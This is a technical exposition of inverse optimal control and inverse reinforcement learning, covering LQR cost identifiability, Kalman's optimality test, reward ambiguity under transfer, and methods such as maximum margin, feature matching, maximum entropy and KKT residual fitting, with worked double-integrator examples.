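A demonstrator who picks the best of a few separate actions leaves the learner with only inequalities. A continuous control is more informative. Suppose the demonstrator pushes with a force of exactly 2 when 1.9 and 2.1 were just as possible. Neither a slightly larger nor a slightly smaller force can be better, so the derivative of the total cost with respect to force must be zero at 2. For a control-affine system with cost l(x) + ½uᵀRu, this is the condition that gave the optimal policy:

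g(x)ᵀ∇V*(x) = −Ru

If the learner has g and R as well as the observed u, it can compute how steeply V* rises in every direction the controls can push the state. The slope of V* in the other directions remains ambiguous.

### Linear dynamics and quadratic costs

Control engineers call a policy a controller, and the one they study most comes from linear dynamics, ẋ = Ax + Bu, and a quadratic state cost, ½xᵀQx. The matrix Q is positive semidefinite, which means that xᵀQx is never negative. The value function is then also quadratic, V*(x) = ½xᵀPx, and the optimal controller is u = −Kx, where the matrix K is the gain. Engineers call the whole problem the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR. Here the general formulas for the policy and the state cost become

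RK = BᵀP

Q = KᵀRK − AᵀP − PA

The second line is the Riccati equation, although textbooks usually use the first line to eliminate K from it.

In the forward problem, Q is given, and the equation is quadratic in the unknown P and has many solutions. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) counts at least six for two state variables and at least 70 for four, some of which may have complex entries. Only one stabilises the system. The inverse problem avoids this difficulty because it starts from a gain K that already stabilises the system, and with K known, both equations are linear in P, Q and R. However, many costs may fit that gain, or none may.

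### A hand with momentum

The reaching hand of the first example had no momentum. Now let the person control the force u, with x₁ the hand's position and x₂ its velocity:

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = u

Engineers call this system the double integrator. Let the cost per unit of time be ½(xᵀQx + u²), so that R = 1. The force acts only on the velocity, so the gain is the bottom row of P, [p₁₂, p₂₂], and the Riccati equation gives

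- Q₁₁ = p₁₂²
- Q₁₂ = p₁₂p₂₂ − p₁₁
- Q₂₂ = p₂₂² − 2p₁₂

Suppose noiseless demonstrations show the gain [1, √3]. Then p₁₂ = 1 and p₂₂ = √3, so Q₁₁ and Q₂₂ both equal 1. But p₁₁ doesn't appear in the gain, and Q₁₂ = √3 − p₁₁. Q is positive semidefinite whenever Q₁₂ lies between −1 and 1, so every p₁₁ from 0.73 to 2.73 fits the behaviour exactly. The value function at position 1 and velocity 0 is ½p₁₁, so the learner's estimate of it could vary by a factor of 3.7.

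The off-diagonal entry adds Q₁₂x₁x₂ to the running cost, which is a form of potential shaping in continuous time. Velocity is the rate of change of position, so x₁x₂ is the rate of change of ½x₁². Over a movement that ends at the cup, the integral of x₁x₂ is −½x₁² at the starting point, whatever path the hand takes.

If the learner assumes that Q is diagonal, so that it penalizes position and velocity separately, the only solution is p₁₁ = √3 and Q = I, the identity matrix. This assumption may be sensible for reaching, but the demonstrations can't confirm it.

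The same thing happens in larger systems. The learner can add to P any symmetric matrix X with XB = 0, and subtract AᵀX + XA from Q, without changing the gain. Even when R is known, this leaves (n − m)(n − m + 1)/2 free numbers for a system with n state variables and m independent controls, though the new Q must stay positive semidefinite. The hand has one free number, while a robot arm with seven joints, seven motors and 14 state variables has 28.

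### Kalman's test

Some stable controllers are not optimal for any suitable cost. The gain [1, 1] also brings the hand to rest at the cup, but it would need Q₂₂ = 1 − 2 = −1, so the demonstrator would have to value speed for its own sake. Changing R doesn't help, because with a single control it only changes the unit of cost.

Kalman's frequency test settles such cases without a search for the cost. For a single control and R = 1, a stabilising gain K is optimal for some positive semidefinite Q exactly when

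|1 + K(jωI − A)⁻¹B| ≥ 1 for every frequency ω

where j is the square root of −1. To see what the inequality means physically, imagine someone shaking the hand with a force that oscillates at frequency ω. The demonstrator's reaction multiplies the total oscillating force on the hand by one over the left-hand side. An optimal controller therefore never amplifies such a force at the point where the control acts.

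The inequality follows from the Riccati equation. Write z for (jωI − A)⁻¹B, a column of complex numbers that describes how strongly each state variable swings in response to an oscillating force, and with what delay. Some algebra gives

|1 + Kz|² = 1 + z̄ᵀQz

where the bar marks the complex conjugate. The last term can't be negative if Q is positive semidefinite. Kalman also proved the harder converse, that a stabilising gain which passes at every frequency is optimal for some such Q.

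For the double integrator with gain [k₁, k₂], the squared left-hand side is

1 + (k₂² − 2k₁)/ω² + k₁²/ω⁴

The two numerators are Q₂₂ and Q₁₁. Q₁₂ does not appear because position and velocity are a quarter of a cycle apart in a steady oscillation, so their product averages zero. A gain [k₁, k₂] therefore passes the test exactly when k₂² is at least 2k₁. The gain [1, √3] passes, but [1, 1] fails at every frequency above 1, and at ω = √2 the demonstrator's reaction amplifies the shaking by about 15%.

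A hand released at rest overshoots the cup by at most 4.3% of the starting distance if k₂² ≥ 2k₁, but by 16% under the gain [1, 1]. An observer who sees a linear demonstrator overshoot by 10% can therefore rule out every cost of this form, unless the assumed dynamics are wrong.

### The test as a convex problem

With several controls, checking frequencies is less convenient. Palan, McCauley and colleagues (2020), in *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint*, use a later version of the test that a computer can solve directly. They work in discrete time, xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ plus a random disturbance, and write the controller as u = Kx without the minus sign. The gain is optimal for some quadratic cost if there are matrices P, Q and R with

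Q + AᵀP(A + BK) − P = 0

RK + BᵀP(A + BK) = 0

where P and Q are positive semidefinite and R is positive definite, so that every nonzero control costs something. For a given K, the set of solutions is convex: any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution. Standard software can find a member of such a set or establish that it is empty. In the double integrator, the set with R = 1 is the interval of p₁₁ from 0.73 to 2.73.

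Palan and colleagues mainly want to learn a good controller from very few demonstrations. They fit K to noisy recorded actions and require that K pass the test, which rules out unstable controllers. The joint problem is no longer convex, because K now multiplies P and R, so they alternate between improving K and improving the three cost matrices, which may not find the best answer. In experiments on random systems with four state variables, two controls and heavy noise in the actions, ordinary fitting sometimes produced a controller with infinite cost, but the constrained version never did.

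They make no such claim for the costs their method finds. Palan and colleagues note that the cost behind a linear controller isn't unique even up to scale, so the recovered Q and R may differ from the demonstrator's even when the controller is exactly right. *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (2023) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for this to happen in a related infinite-horizon problem. Its target is also only a Q that yields the correct gain.

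### Equally good fits on a new plant

Whether this matters depends on what the learner does next. On the same plant (the engineer's word for the system under control), every cost in the interval yields the same controller. Now suppose a band carries the hand towards the cup at a speed equal to its distance from it. The first equation becomes

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₂

and x₂ is now only the part of the velocity that the person's force controls. The demonstrator's true cost has Q = I. The learner takes one of the costs that fitted the old behaviour and solves the new problem with it. The last column shows how much more its controller costs than the best one, measured by the true cost from the state (1, 1).

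| Learner's Q₁₂ | p₁₁ on the old plant | Gain on the new plant | Extra true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | [0.551, 1.449] | 7.5% |
| 0 (true) | 1.73 | [0.217, 1.197] | 0 |
| −0.5 | 2.23 | [0, 1] | 6.8% |
| −0.9 | 2.63 | [−0.254, 0.701] | 76% |
| −1 | 2.73 | [−0.414, 0.414] | infinite |

With the band attached, x₁x₂ equals x₁² plus the rate of change of ½x₁², so an off-diagonal entry that was harmless without the band now changes the cost of being away from the cup. An entry of −0.5 cancels that cost, which is why the position gain in the third row is zero. With an entry of −1, the learned cost of staying at (1, 1), where the band's pull and x₂ balance, is zero, and the resulting controller leaves the hand there indefinitely.

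Copying the old gain [1, √3] unchanged would give a cost 30% above the optimum. Inferring a cost and solving again does better than copying in the first three rows and much worse in the last two, although all five costs fitted the demonstrations equally well. The usual argument that costs transfer better than policies holds only if the inferred cost is right or close to it.

### Deadlines

A demonstrator with a deadline reveals more, because its gain changes as time runs out. In the standard version, the demonstrator minimises the running cost up to a known final time and then pays a terminal cost, ½xᵀFx. The matrix P now varies with time, equals F at the deadline, and satisfies

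Ṗ = PBR⁻¹BᵀP − AᵀP − PA − Q

For the hand, the learner can determine p₁₂ and p₂₂ at every moment from the changing gain. Their rates of change then give Q₂₂ and the sum p₁₁ + Q₁₂, and the rate of change of that sum gives Q₁₁. The learner still doesn't know how the sum divides between p₁₁ and Q₁₂. If it knows the terminal cost, it knows p₁₁ at the deadline and can work out all of Q. Otherwise the earlier ambiguity remains, because raising Q₁₂ and lowering the terminal weight on position by the same amount leaves the controller unchanged.

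*Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* describes this ambiguity for any linear system with fewer controls than state variables. It then studies uniqueness when the terminal matrix is restricted to a multiple of Q, which would resolve the ambiguity for the hand. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) gives sufficient conditions under which exact observations of a finite-horizon problem determine Q.

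At each step, many industrial controllers plan a fixed time ahead, carry out the first action and plan again. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) shows that the observed actions give polynomial equations in the unknown cost and some auxiliary quantities. If these equations have finitely many solutions, a computer can list the possible costs and check whether there is only one. Otherwise, a continuum of costs is consistent with the same actions.

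One such continuum arises when Q and R are known and the learner is trying to recover the linear terms of the cost, which shift the optimal resting point. These terms affect the controller only by adding a constant offset to its first action. The offset has one entry per control, but the linear terms have one coefficient per control and one per state variable, so the learner can't recover them all.

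### More than one control

The examples so far had one control and a known R. With two or more controls, it can be impossible to infer anything about the relative weights in R from the controller. Suppose two joints, a shoulder and a wrist, each follow ẋ = u, and the demonstrator's controller is u = −x. This controller is optimal for the cost ½(xᵀRx + uᵀRu) for any positive definite R. Moving the shoulder could be penalized a thousand times as heavily as moving the wrist, as long as displacement of the shoulder is also penalized a thousand times as heavily.

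Other controllers are not optimal for any R. One example is a hand that moves in a plane, again with ẋ = u, and spirals into the cup. If R = I, the equation for V* requires the hand always to move in the direction in which V* falls fastest. At every point on a circle around the cup, the spiralling hand's velocity has a component in the same direction around the circle, so V* would have to fall all the way round and yet return to its starting value, which is impossible.

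Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, state the general conditions, which come from earlier work. With the sign convention u = −Kx, and m controls, some positive definite R and positive semidefinite P satisfy RK = BᵀP exactly when

- KB has m linearly independent real eigenvectors,
- none of its eigenvalues is negative, and
- KB has the same rank as K.

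For the spiral, KB has complex eigenvalues, so no constant R works. Even when all three conditions hold, Q may not be acceptable. For the hand with momentum, the gain [1, 1] satisfies them but requires a negative Q₂₂.

Cao, Li and colleagues also ask when a learner can recover R. They consider a demonstrator with a deadline and suppose the learner knows Q and the terminal cost. Then R is unique if and only if the rows of K(t), one for each control, are linearly independent over the whole period. This condition fails if two muscles act on the system in exactly the same way.

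Jean and Maslovskaya assume richer data, in which the learner is given the optimal path between every pair of states for every possible duration. *Inverse Optimal Control Problem* (2018) defines a reduced class of costs for linear systems, and *Inverse Optimal Control Problem in the Non Autonomous Linear-Quadratic Case* (2024) extends the work to dynamics that change over time. Each path is the sum of a part that decays under one gain, K₊, and a part that grows under another, K₋. Together, the two gains contain all the information about the cost that the paths provide.

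They allow costs in which state and control interact, and prove that any cost in their class has the same optimal paths as

(u + K₊x)ᵀR(u + K₊x)

which is a penalty for departing from the stabilising controller. All the hand's costs with Q₁₂ between −1 and 1 reduce to the same penalty, (u + x₁ + √3x₂)². In this canonical form, only R can still differ. Jean and Maslovskaya prove that R is unique up to a constant factor unless the problem has what they call a product structure. Roughly, it then splits into independent parts whose costs the learner can rescale separately, as with the shoulder and wrist. When the dynamics don't change over time, uniqueness is generic, so the exceptions are rare.

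The canonical cost is unique partly because it omits the demonstrator's preferences about the state. Minimizing it on the plant with the band gives the old gain [1, √3], with the same 30% extra cost as copying. Even the gain [1, 1] is optimal for a penalty of this form, (u + x₁ + x₂)². Obermayer and Muckler's warning applies here: every controller is optimal for some cost if the class of costs is broad enough.

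### Nonlinear systems

In a nonlinear control-affine system with known R, the controller again determines gᵀ∇V* at every state. If g is square and invertible, with as many independent controls as state variables, the learner can solve for ∇V* and integrate it to get V* up to a constant. Setting V* to zero at the target fixes the constant. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation then gives the state cost l.

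With fewer controls, the learner can add to V* any smooth function W with gᵀ∇W = 0. The controller stays the same, and the state cost changes from l to

l(x) − ∇W(x)ᵀf(x)

The new state cost and the new value function must both remain positive away from the target. For the hand with momentum, W can be any function of position alone, and the state cost becomes ½x₁² + ½x₂² − W′(x₁)x₂. This is positive away from the cup for all velocities as long as the slope W′(x₁) is smaller in magnitude than x₁, as it is for W = 1 − cos x₁. The number p₁₁ was the only free choice earlier because only quadratic costs were allowed. Without that restriction, the learner can choose a whole function.

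Comparing the number of controls with the number of state variables can overstate the ambiguity in V*. The condition gᵀ∇W = 0 means that W stays constant along any motion the controls produce without the drift. In the double integrator, such motions change only the velocity, so the condition lets W vary with position. A car has three state variables (two for location and one for heading) and only two controls, but it can reach any location and heading by driving and steering. W must therefore be the same everywhere, which makes V* unique up to a constant. This argument requires smooth value functions, and a parking car's value function can have kinks.

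*Injectivity of the inverse optimal control problem for control-affine systems* (Jean and Maslovskaya, 2019) sets out a general approach to uniqueness for quadratic costs and describes the exceptions for a special subclass of these systems. Their 2024 paper links this to the linear theory by showing that if two costs have the same optimal paths, then under suitable conditions the linear approximations around one of those paths also have the same optimal paths. For systems without drift, a cost can act as a measure of length, and *On projective and affine equivalence of sub-Riemannian metrics* (2018) treats uniqueness as the geometric question of when two such measures have the same shortest paths.

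The convex test also has a nonlinear version. Pauwels, Henrion and Lasserre (2014), in *Linear Conic Optimization for Inverse Optimal Control*, start from recorded trajectories and look for a cost l(x,u) and a function v(x) together. In the simplest form, with dynamics ẋ = f(x,u), these must satisfy

l(x,u) + ∇v(x)ᵀf(x,u) ≥ 0

for all states and controls, with equality along the recorded trajectories. The inequality means that no control can make v fall faster than cost accumulates. The equality means that the demonstrator achieves the fastest possible fall. With suitable conditions at the end of the movement, this proves that the trajectories are globally optimal. Both conditions are linear in l and v, so the solutions again form a convex set. Pauwels and colleagues approximate the two functions with polynomials.

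That convex set also contains useless answers. If l = −∇vᵀf everywhere, every trajectory satisfies the equality, so any behaviour is optimal under that cost. Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, note the same problem in discrete time, where a constant cost is one example. They also observe that doing nothing is optimal for both u² and u⁴, so that behaviour does not determine the form of the control cost. They leave the identifiability of the cost to future work and concentrate on recovering the policy.

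### The inverse optimality theorem

Engineers often have no particular cost in mind and use a control Lyapunov function just to get the system to its target. *A Receding Horizon Generalization of Pointwise Min-Norm Controllers* (Primbs, Nevistić and Doyle, 2000) defines this as a continuously differentiable function V that is zero at the target, is positive everywhere else, and grows without bound far from the target. The definition also requires that at every state other than the target, some control makes V decrease.

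Freeman and Kokotović proved in *Inverse Optimality in Robust Stabilization* (1996) that every robust control Lyapunov function is the value function of a game between the controller and the disturbance, with a meaningful cost. A function is a robust control Lyapunov function if some permitted control makes it decrease under every permitted disturbance. A cost is meaningful if it is positive away from the target and penalises effort. As *Generating a robustly stabilizable class of nonlinear systems* (2021) points out, the theorem allows explicit constraints on controls and disturbances, whereas a related theory called converse optimality requires both to be unconstrained.

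Without disturbances or limits on the controls, the core of the argument is short. Let the price of effort be 1/ρ(x), a positive number that may vary with the state, so that effort costs |u|²/(2ρ(x)). The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation then requires the state cost to be

l(x) = ½ρ(x)|g(x)ᵀ∇V(x)|² − ∇V(x)ᵀf(x)

At states where the controls can't affect V, the first term is zero. The drift alone must then make V decrease, so the second term makes l positive. At all other states, a large enough ρ makes l positive. V is then the value function for this cost, and the optimal controller is u = −ρ(x)g(x)ᵀ∇V(x). Keeping the controller continuous near the target requires further care.

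This is consistent with the example of the gain [1, 1], which stabilises the hand but isn't optimal for any quadratic cost of the standard form, because the cost that makes V a value function may have a different optimal controller. For example, V = x₁² + x₁x₂ + ½x₂² is a control Lyapunov function for the hand. With ρ = 1, the formula gives the controller u = −(x₁ + x₂), which is the gain [1, 1], but the state cost is −½ at position 0 and velocity 1. With ρ = 3, the state cost is 1.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + 0.5x₂², which is positive everywhere except at the target. V is then the value function of a positive cost, but the optimal controller for that cost is u = −3(x₁ + x₂), which pushes three times as hard as the demonstrator did.

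The theorem starts from a function and leaves the weight on control effort, R, free, so the controller can be chosen to suit that function. In the inverse problem, the controller comes from the demonstrator and R may already be fixed. Letting R vary with the state doesn't make the gain [1, 1] optimal for a nonnegative state cost either, at least if R is continuous and positive at the target and V is twice continuously differentiable there. Close to the target R is nearly constant, and the calculation that gave Q₂₂ = −1 applies again.

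Engineers can derive a controller from a control Lyapunov function V in several ways. One is to apply, at each state, the smallest control that makes V fall at a chosen rate. Primbs and colleagues report that such controllers are optimal for a meaningful cost under suitable technical conditions. Another way is to use Sontag's formula. Bongard and Lohmann (2026), in *Control Lyapunov Functions for Optimality in Sontag-Type Control*, point out that the cost this formula minimises depends on the choice of V, and that the effect of this choice on performance is unclear. They propose using the value function of a linear quadratic regulator as V. The controller then minimises an ordinary quadratic cost near the target, but farther out the cost still depends on V.

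## How do methods choose one reward among many?

A learner that must return a single reward or cost needs a rule for choosing among those that fit the demonstrations. The rule may simply favour some rewards over others, or it may come from a model of how the demonstrator's choices vary. The methods below first estimate a reward or cost, then solve the forward problem to get a policy. Other methods fit the value function directly.

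### The largest margin

For a demonstrator who always takes the best action, Ng and Russell's optimality condition says that the observed action a₁ must lead to next states at least as valuable, on average, as any other action does. Call the amount by which a₁ beats its closest competitor the margin in that state. Ng and Russell choose the reward with the largest total margin:

maximise Σₛ minₐ [(Pₐ₁ − Pₐ)(I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹R]ₛ − κ Σₛ |R(s)|

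The minimum runs over all actions other than a₁, and R must satisfy the optimality condition. The second sum is a penalty, weighted by κ, that favours rewards that are zero in most states. Each |R(s)| must also stay below a fixed bound. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that the differences could otherwise grow arbitrarily large.

This optimization problem is a linear program. Each state gets one extra variable for the smallest margin and another for |R(s)|, and everything else is linear in R, so standard software can find the best reward without solving any forward problems. The observed policy is optimal under the resulting reward. If the smallest margin is positive in every state, it is the only optimal policy, so solving the forward problem recovers it exactly.

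The program does not recover the size of the demonstrator's rewards. In the world with states A and B, where the demonstrator moves to B and stays there, the margin in each state is R(B) − R(A). With a bound of 1 and κ below 2, the program returns R(B) = 1 and R(A) = −1, whether the demonstrator's own rewards differ by 1.9 or by 0.01. With κ above 2, it returns zero everywhere. There is no particular reason to think demonstrators' preferences are as strong as the bound allows.

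Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich's maximum margin planning (2006) looks for a reward that makes the demonstration better than every alternative by a margin, which is larger for alternatives that differ more from the demonstration. Slack variables allow some violations of the margin but penalise them. Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2013), in *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems*, describe the steps for a cost that is a weighted sum of known features. The learner solves the forward problem with a bonus for departing from the demonstration, adjusts the weights to bring the resulting feature totals closer to the demonstrator's, and repeats. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that the method has serious trouble when no single reward makes the demonstrations clearly better than every alternative,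 which they say is common with imperfect demonstrators.

### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng avoid much of the ambiguity by asking only for a policy that performs well. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). The list φ(s) contains k numbers between 0 and 1, such as whether a car has just crashed or is in the middle lane, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The feature expectations of a policy π are the average discounted totals of these features:

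μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The policy's average total reward is then w·μ(π). Write μ_D for the demonstrator's feature expectations, and suppose that a learned policy π̂ comes within a distance ε of them. For any allowed weights,

|w·μ(π̂) − w·μ_D| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π̂) − μ_D‖ ≤ ε

where the double bars denote the length of a vector. The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second uses the fact that a vector's length is never more than the sum of its entries' absolute values, so ‖w‖ is at most 1.

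The true weights are among the allowed ones, so the learned policy's total reward is within ε of the demonstrator's, even if those weights remain unknown. If the demonstrator is optimal, the learned policy's optimality gap is at most ε, averaged over the starting states.

To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng alternate between guessing a reward and solving for its best policy:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
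2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most ε.
4. Otherwise solve the forward problem for those weights, add the new policy to the list and return to step 2.

When the procedure stops, at least one policy on the list performs within ε of the demonstrator under the true reward. A person can inspect the policies and pick one, or the learner can mix them. To mix them, it picks one policy at random at the start and follows it throughout, using probabilities that bring the average features as close as possible to the demonstrator's.

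A mixture of policies can match the demonstrator's feature expectations without behaving like the demonstrator. Suppose a demonstrator in the two-state world starts in A and switches states at every step. With γ = 0.9 and one feature for being in each state, its feature expectations are 5.26 for A and 4.74 for B. A learner that stays in A forever with probability 0.47, and otherwise moves to B and stays there, has the same feature expectations. It therefore earns the same average total as the demonstrator for every reward on the two states, although it never alternates between them in any run.

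If the demonstrator alternates because it enjoys the walk, the learner can't recover that preference, since the features don't include walking. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest part of the reward that the features leave out.

The number of iterations needed is at most of order k/((1 − γ)²ε²), apart from a logarithmic factor. Feature expectations estimated from enough recordings also suffice. With ten features and γ = 0.9, the bound implies that about 12,000 recordings are enough for the learned policy's total to come within 1 of the demonstrator's, with 95% confidence. Totals on this scale can't exceed 10.

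### Maximum entropy

Feature matching leaves two things open, as Ziebart and colleagues point out: many rewards make the same policy optimal, and many policies have the same feature totals. Their rule is to choose the most spread-out behaviour that matches the demonstrator's features. Among all probability distributions over paths ζ with the right average features, they take the one with the greatest entropy. For deterministic dynamics, it has the form

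P(ζ) = exp(w·φ(ζ)) / Z(w)

where φ(ζ) now stands for the feature totals along the path and Z(w) is the sum of the numerators over all possible paths. The weights arise as the Lagrange multipliers that enforce the match, one per feature, and the learner reads them as a reward. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the result as the "most non-committal" reward consistent with the observed features.

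Finding these weights is the same as maximizing the likelihood of the demonstrations. The average log-likelihood is w·φ̄ − log Z(w), where φ̄ is the average of the observed feature totals. Differentiating log Z(w) gives the model's own average features, so the gradient is

φ̄ − Σ P(ζ)φ(ζ)

which is observed features minus expected features. For example, a driver chooses between two routes that differ only in having one left turn or three, and takes the first 80% of the time. The observed average is 1.4 turns. With a weight of zero, the model predicts an average of 2, so the gradient is −0.6 and the learner lowers the weight on turns. It stops at −0.69 per turn, where the model also predicts 1.4.

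When the log-likelihood is at its maximum, the learned policy's expected features match the demonstrator's, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee applies. If the dynamics are deterministic, every local maximum is global, but more than one set of weights can reach it. Without discounting, potential shaping adds the same amount to the reward of every path between two given endpoints. If the features can express such a change, the data cannot determine the weights uniquely.

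Noiseless demonstrations cause a different problem. If the driver always takes the route with one turn, the observed average is 1, which no finite weight can reproduce, so the likelihood keeps rising as the weight on turns goes to minus infinity. The same happens whenever some reward in the class makes every demonstrated path strictly better than its alternatives. A penalty on large weights keeps them finite, but it also determines how strongly the driver seems to dislike turns, much as the bound does in the maximum margin method.

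Each gradient step requires solving the forward problem again, because the expected features depend on the current weights. Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected features in two passes. A backward pass starts from the possible end states and computes, for each state, the sum of exp(reward) over all paths from that state. The ratios of these sums give the action probabilities. A forward pass then follows those probabilities from the starting state to find how often the demonstrator is expected to visit each state.

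They tested the method on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, which the model described with 22 features such as road type, speed and turns. To save time, they compared each trip only with a smaller class of reasonable routes. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, they compared the most likely route, given the start and destination, with the one the driver took:

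| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips matched over at least 90% of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Choices modelled one action at a time | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The advantage over the other models was statistically significant but modest, and it concerns predicted routes, since nobody knows the drivers' true rewards.

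The third model in the table makes each action's probability depend on the best path that follows it, so equally good routes can get different probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the destination, and two of them share their first street. This model gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, while maximum entropy gives each route a third.

When the dynamics are random, the 2008 method assumes that chance has only a limited effect on behaviour, and it averages exp(reward) over the possible outcomes. This can make gambles look too attractive. For example, a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that wins or loses 10 with equal probability are worth the same on average. But the average of exp(10) and exp(−10) is about 11,000, while exp(0) is 1, so under this method the demonstrator should take the gamble over 99.9% of the time. Ziebart later developed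 maximum causal entropy, in which each choice depends only on what the demonstrator knows at the time. This method averages the values before exponentiating, which gives the soft-optimal policy and makes the two actions equally likely. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called maximum causal entropy the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning at the time.

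### Sampling instead of solving

A robot arm has too many possible states to go through them all, so Finn, Levine and Abbeel's guided cost learning (2016) estimates Z, the sum of exp(reward) over all paths, from a sample. The learner draws paths from its current policy and weights each by exp(reward) divided by the probability of drawing it, which corrects for the policy producing some paths more often than others. It then adjusts the reward, usually a neural network, to favour the demonstrations over the weighted sample. Finally, it improves the policy a little under the new reward, so that the next sample contains more high-reward paths. If the policy never produces some high-reward paths, the estimate of Z is too low.

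Fu, Luo and Levine's adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (2017) turns the same problem into a contest. A classifier tries to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from the learner's, and the learner trains its policy to make this harder. The classifier gives the probability that a step came from the demonstrator as

exp F / (exp F + π(a|s))

where F is a function to be learned and π is the learner's current policy. If the contest ends in a draw, this probability is ½ everywhere, so F equals log π(a|s), and π is the demonstrator's policy. But log π is the reward with v = 0 from the soft-optimal feasible set, which may not transfer to new dynamics. Fu and colleagues therefore write F as ρ(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), so that h can absorb the potential shaping and ρ can be the reward. They prove that ρ equals the true reward up to a constant if that reward depends only on the state, the transitions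 are deterministic, and chains of links connect all the states. That is the same kind of link that appears in Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's uniqueness condition. The proof also assumes that training reaches the draw, which a contest between two neural networks may not do.

The entropy model remained a standard basis for theory in 2025 and 2026. Shehab and colleagues work within it, as do van der Laan and colleagues, who start from an estimate of the demonstrator's action probabilities, which a learner can get by ordinary classification without adversarial training. This work doesn't establish how well adversarial methods perform in practice. The inner loop of those methods remains computationally demanding. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Differential Dynamic Programming Framework for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that optimising a policy by trial and error inside another optimisation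 can take a great many training rounds.

### Checking the optimality conditions

In continuous control, the most direct approach is to try some cost weights, solve the forward problem, and measure how far the predicted trajectory is from the recorded one. An outer search then adjusts the weights, so the method must solve the forward problem for every set of weights it tries. Mombaur, Truong and Laumond used this bilevel method in 2010 to model how people walk to a goal.

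Residual methods need none. If the recorded trajectory is optimal, it satisfies known equations, and the learner looks for the weights that violate those equations least. For a cost c·φ(x,u) and dynamics ẋ = f(x,u), Johnson and colleagues use the conditions

ṗ + ∇ₓ(c·φ + p·f) = 0 and ∇ᵤ(c·φ + p·f) = 0

Here p(t) is the costate, which equals the gradient of the value function along an optimal trajectory when that gradient exists. The recording supplies x and u, so both equations are linear in the unknowns c, p and ṗ. Minimising the total squared violation then requires solving one Riccati equation and one least-squares problem. The learner must fix the scale of c, because otherwise c = 0 and p = 0 would satisfy the equations exactly. If the demonstrations also satisfy a rank condition, the weights are unique.

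In discrete time, the corresponding equations are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which also cover limits on the state and controls.

Even with perfect recordings, a residual of zero doesn't prove that the demonstration is optimal for the recovered cost. The conditions are necessary for an optimum, but a maximum or a saddle point can satisfy them too. Suppose a demonstrator balances a pole exactly upright with no force, and the learner's features are the height of the pole's tip and the square of the force. At the top, a tiny tilt doesn't change the height to first order, so the conditions hold with p = 0 for any weight on height. A cost that penalises height therefore fits as well as one that rewards it. Given enough time, the optimal policy for the cost that penalises height is to nudge the pole and let it fall.

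The residual also measures the slope of the candidate cost at the recorded action, although the learner usually needs to know how far that action is from the best one. Suppose that near the demonstration a candidate cost is ½h(u − a)², where a is the best action and h the curvature. The slope at the recorded action u is h(u − a). If h is 0.01, an action one unit from the best leaves a residual of only 0.01. Minimising the residual can therefore favour costs that are nearly flat around the demonstration.

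### Noise and limits

Johnson and colleagues derived their method for a demonstrator who is only roughly optimal and whose trajectory the learner records perfectly, but recordings of human motion are rarely perfect. In *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024) criticize many studies using KKT residuals for never solving the forward problem with the recovered weights to check that they reproduce the motion. They cite experiments by Colombel, Daney and Charpillet (2022) with a two-joint arm, in which noise of just 0.1° led to large errors in both the weights and the trajectory.

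Bečanović and colleagues use the same equations as constraints. They search for the weights together with a new trajectory that satisfies these constraints exactly and is as close as possible to the recording. They therefore measure the misfit as a distance in joint angles, as in the bilevel method.

The method was tested in simulation on a two-joint arm reaching forward for 1.2 seconds. The cost was a weighted sum of five terms, including joint velocity, torque and jerk. Noise was added to each joint at 11 levels, from 0.1° to 10°, with one demonstration for each combination of levels. The error in the recovered trajectory grew steadily with the noise. Computing time averaged 0.549 seconds, against 8.240 seconds for the bilevel method.

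The recovered weights were also close to the true ones at most noise levels. At a few levels they were far off even though the trajectories matched well. Bečanović and colleagues attribute this to overlapping cost terms, because penalising joint velocity and penalising joint jerk produce similar motions. The error hardly matters to someone who only wants to reproduce the reach, but a biomechanist who wants to know whether people minimise jerk would get a wrong answer despite the good fit. The simulation had no limits on force or position, and the method can settle on a saddle point, although this didn't happen in the tests.

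Comparing trajectories by distance can also be misleading. If a gust pushes a drone off course and the demonstrator steers it back, every later position reflects the same gust. Cao, Xu and colleagues show that treating these deviations as independent errors biases the recovered cost, and compare the feedback policies instead.

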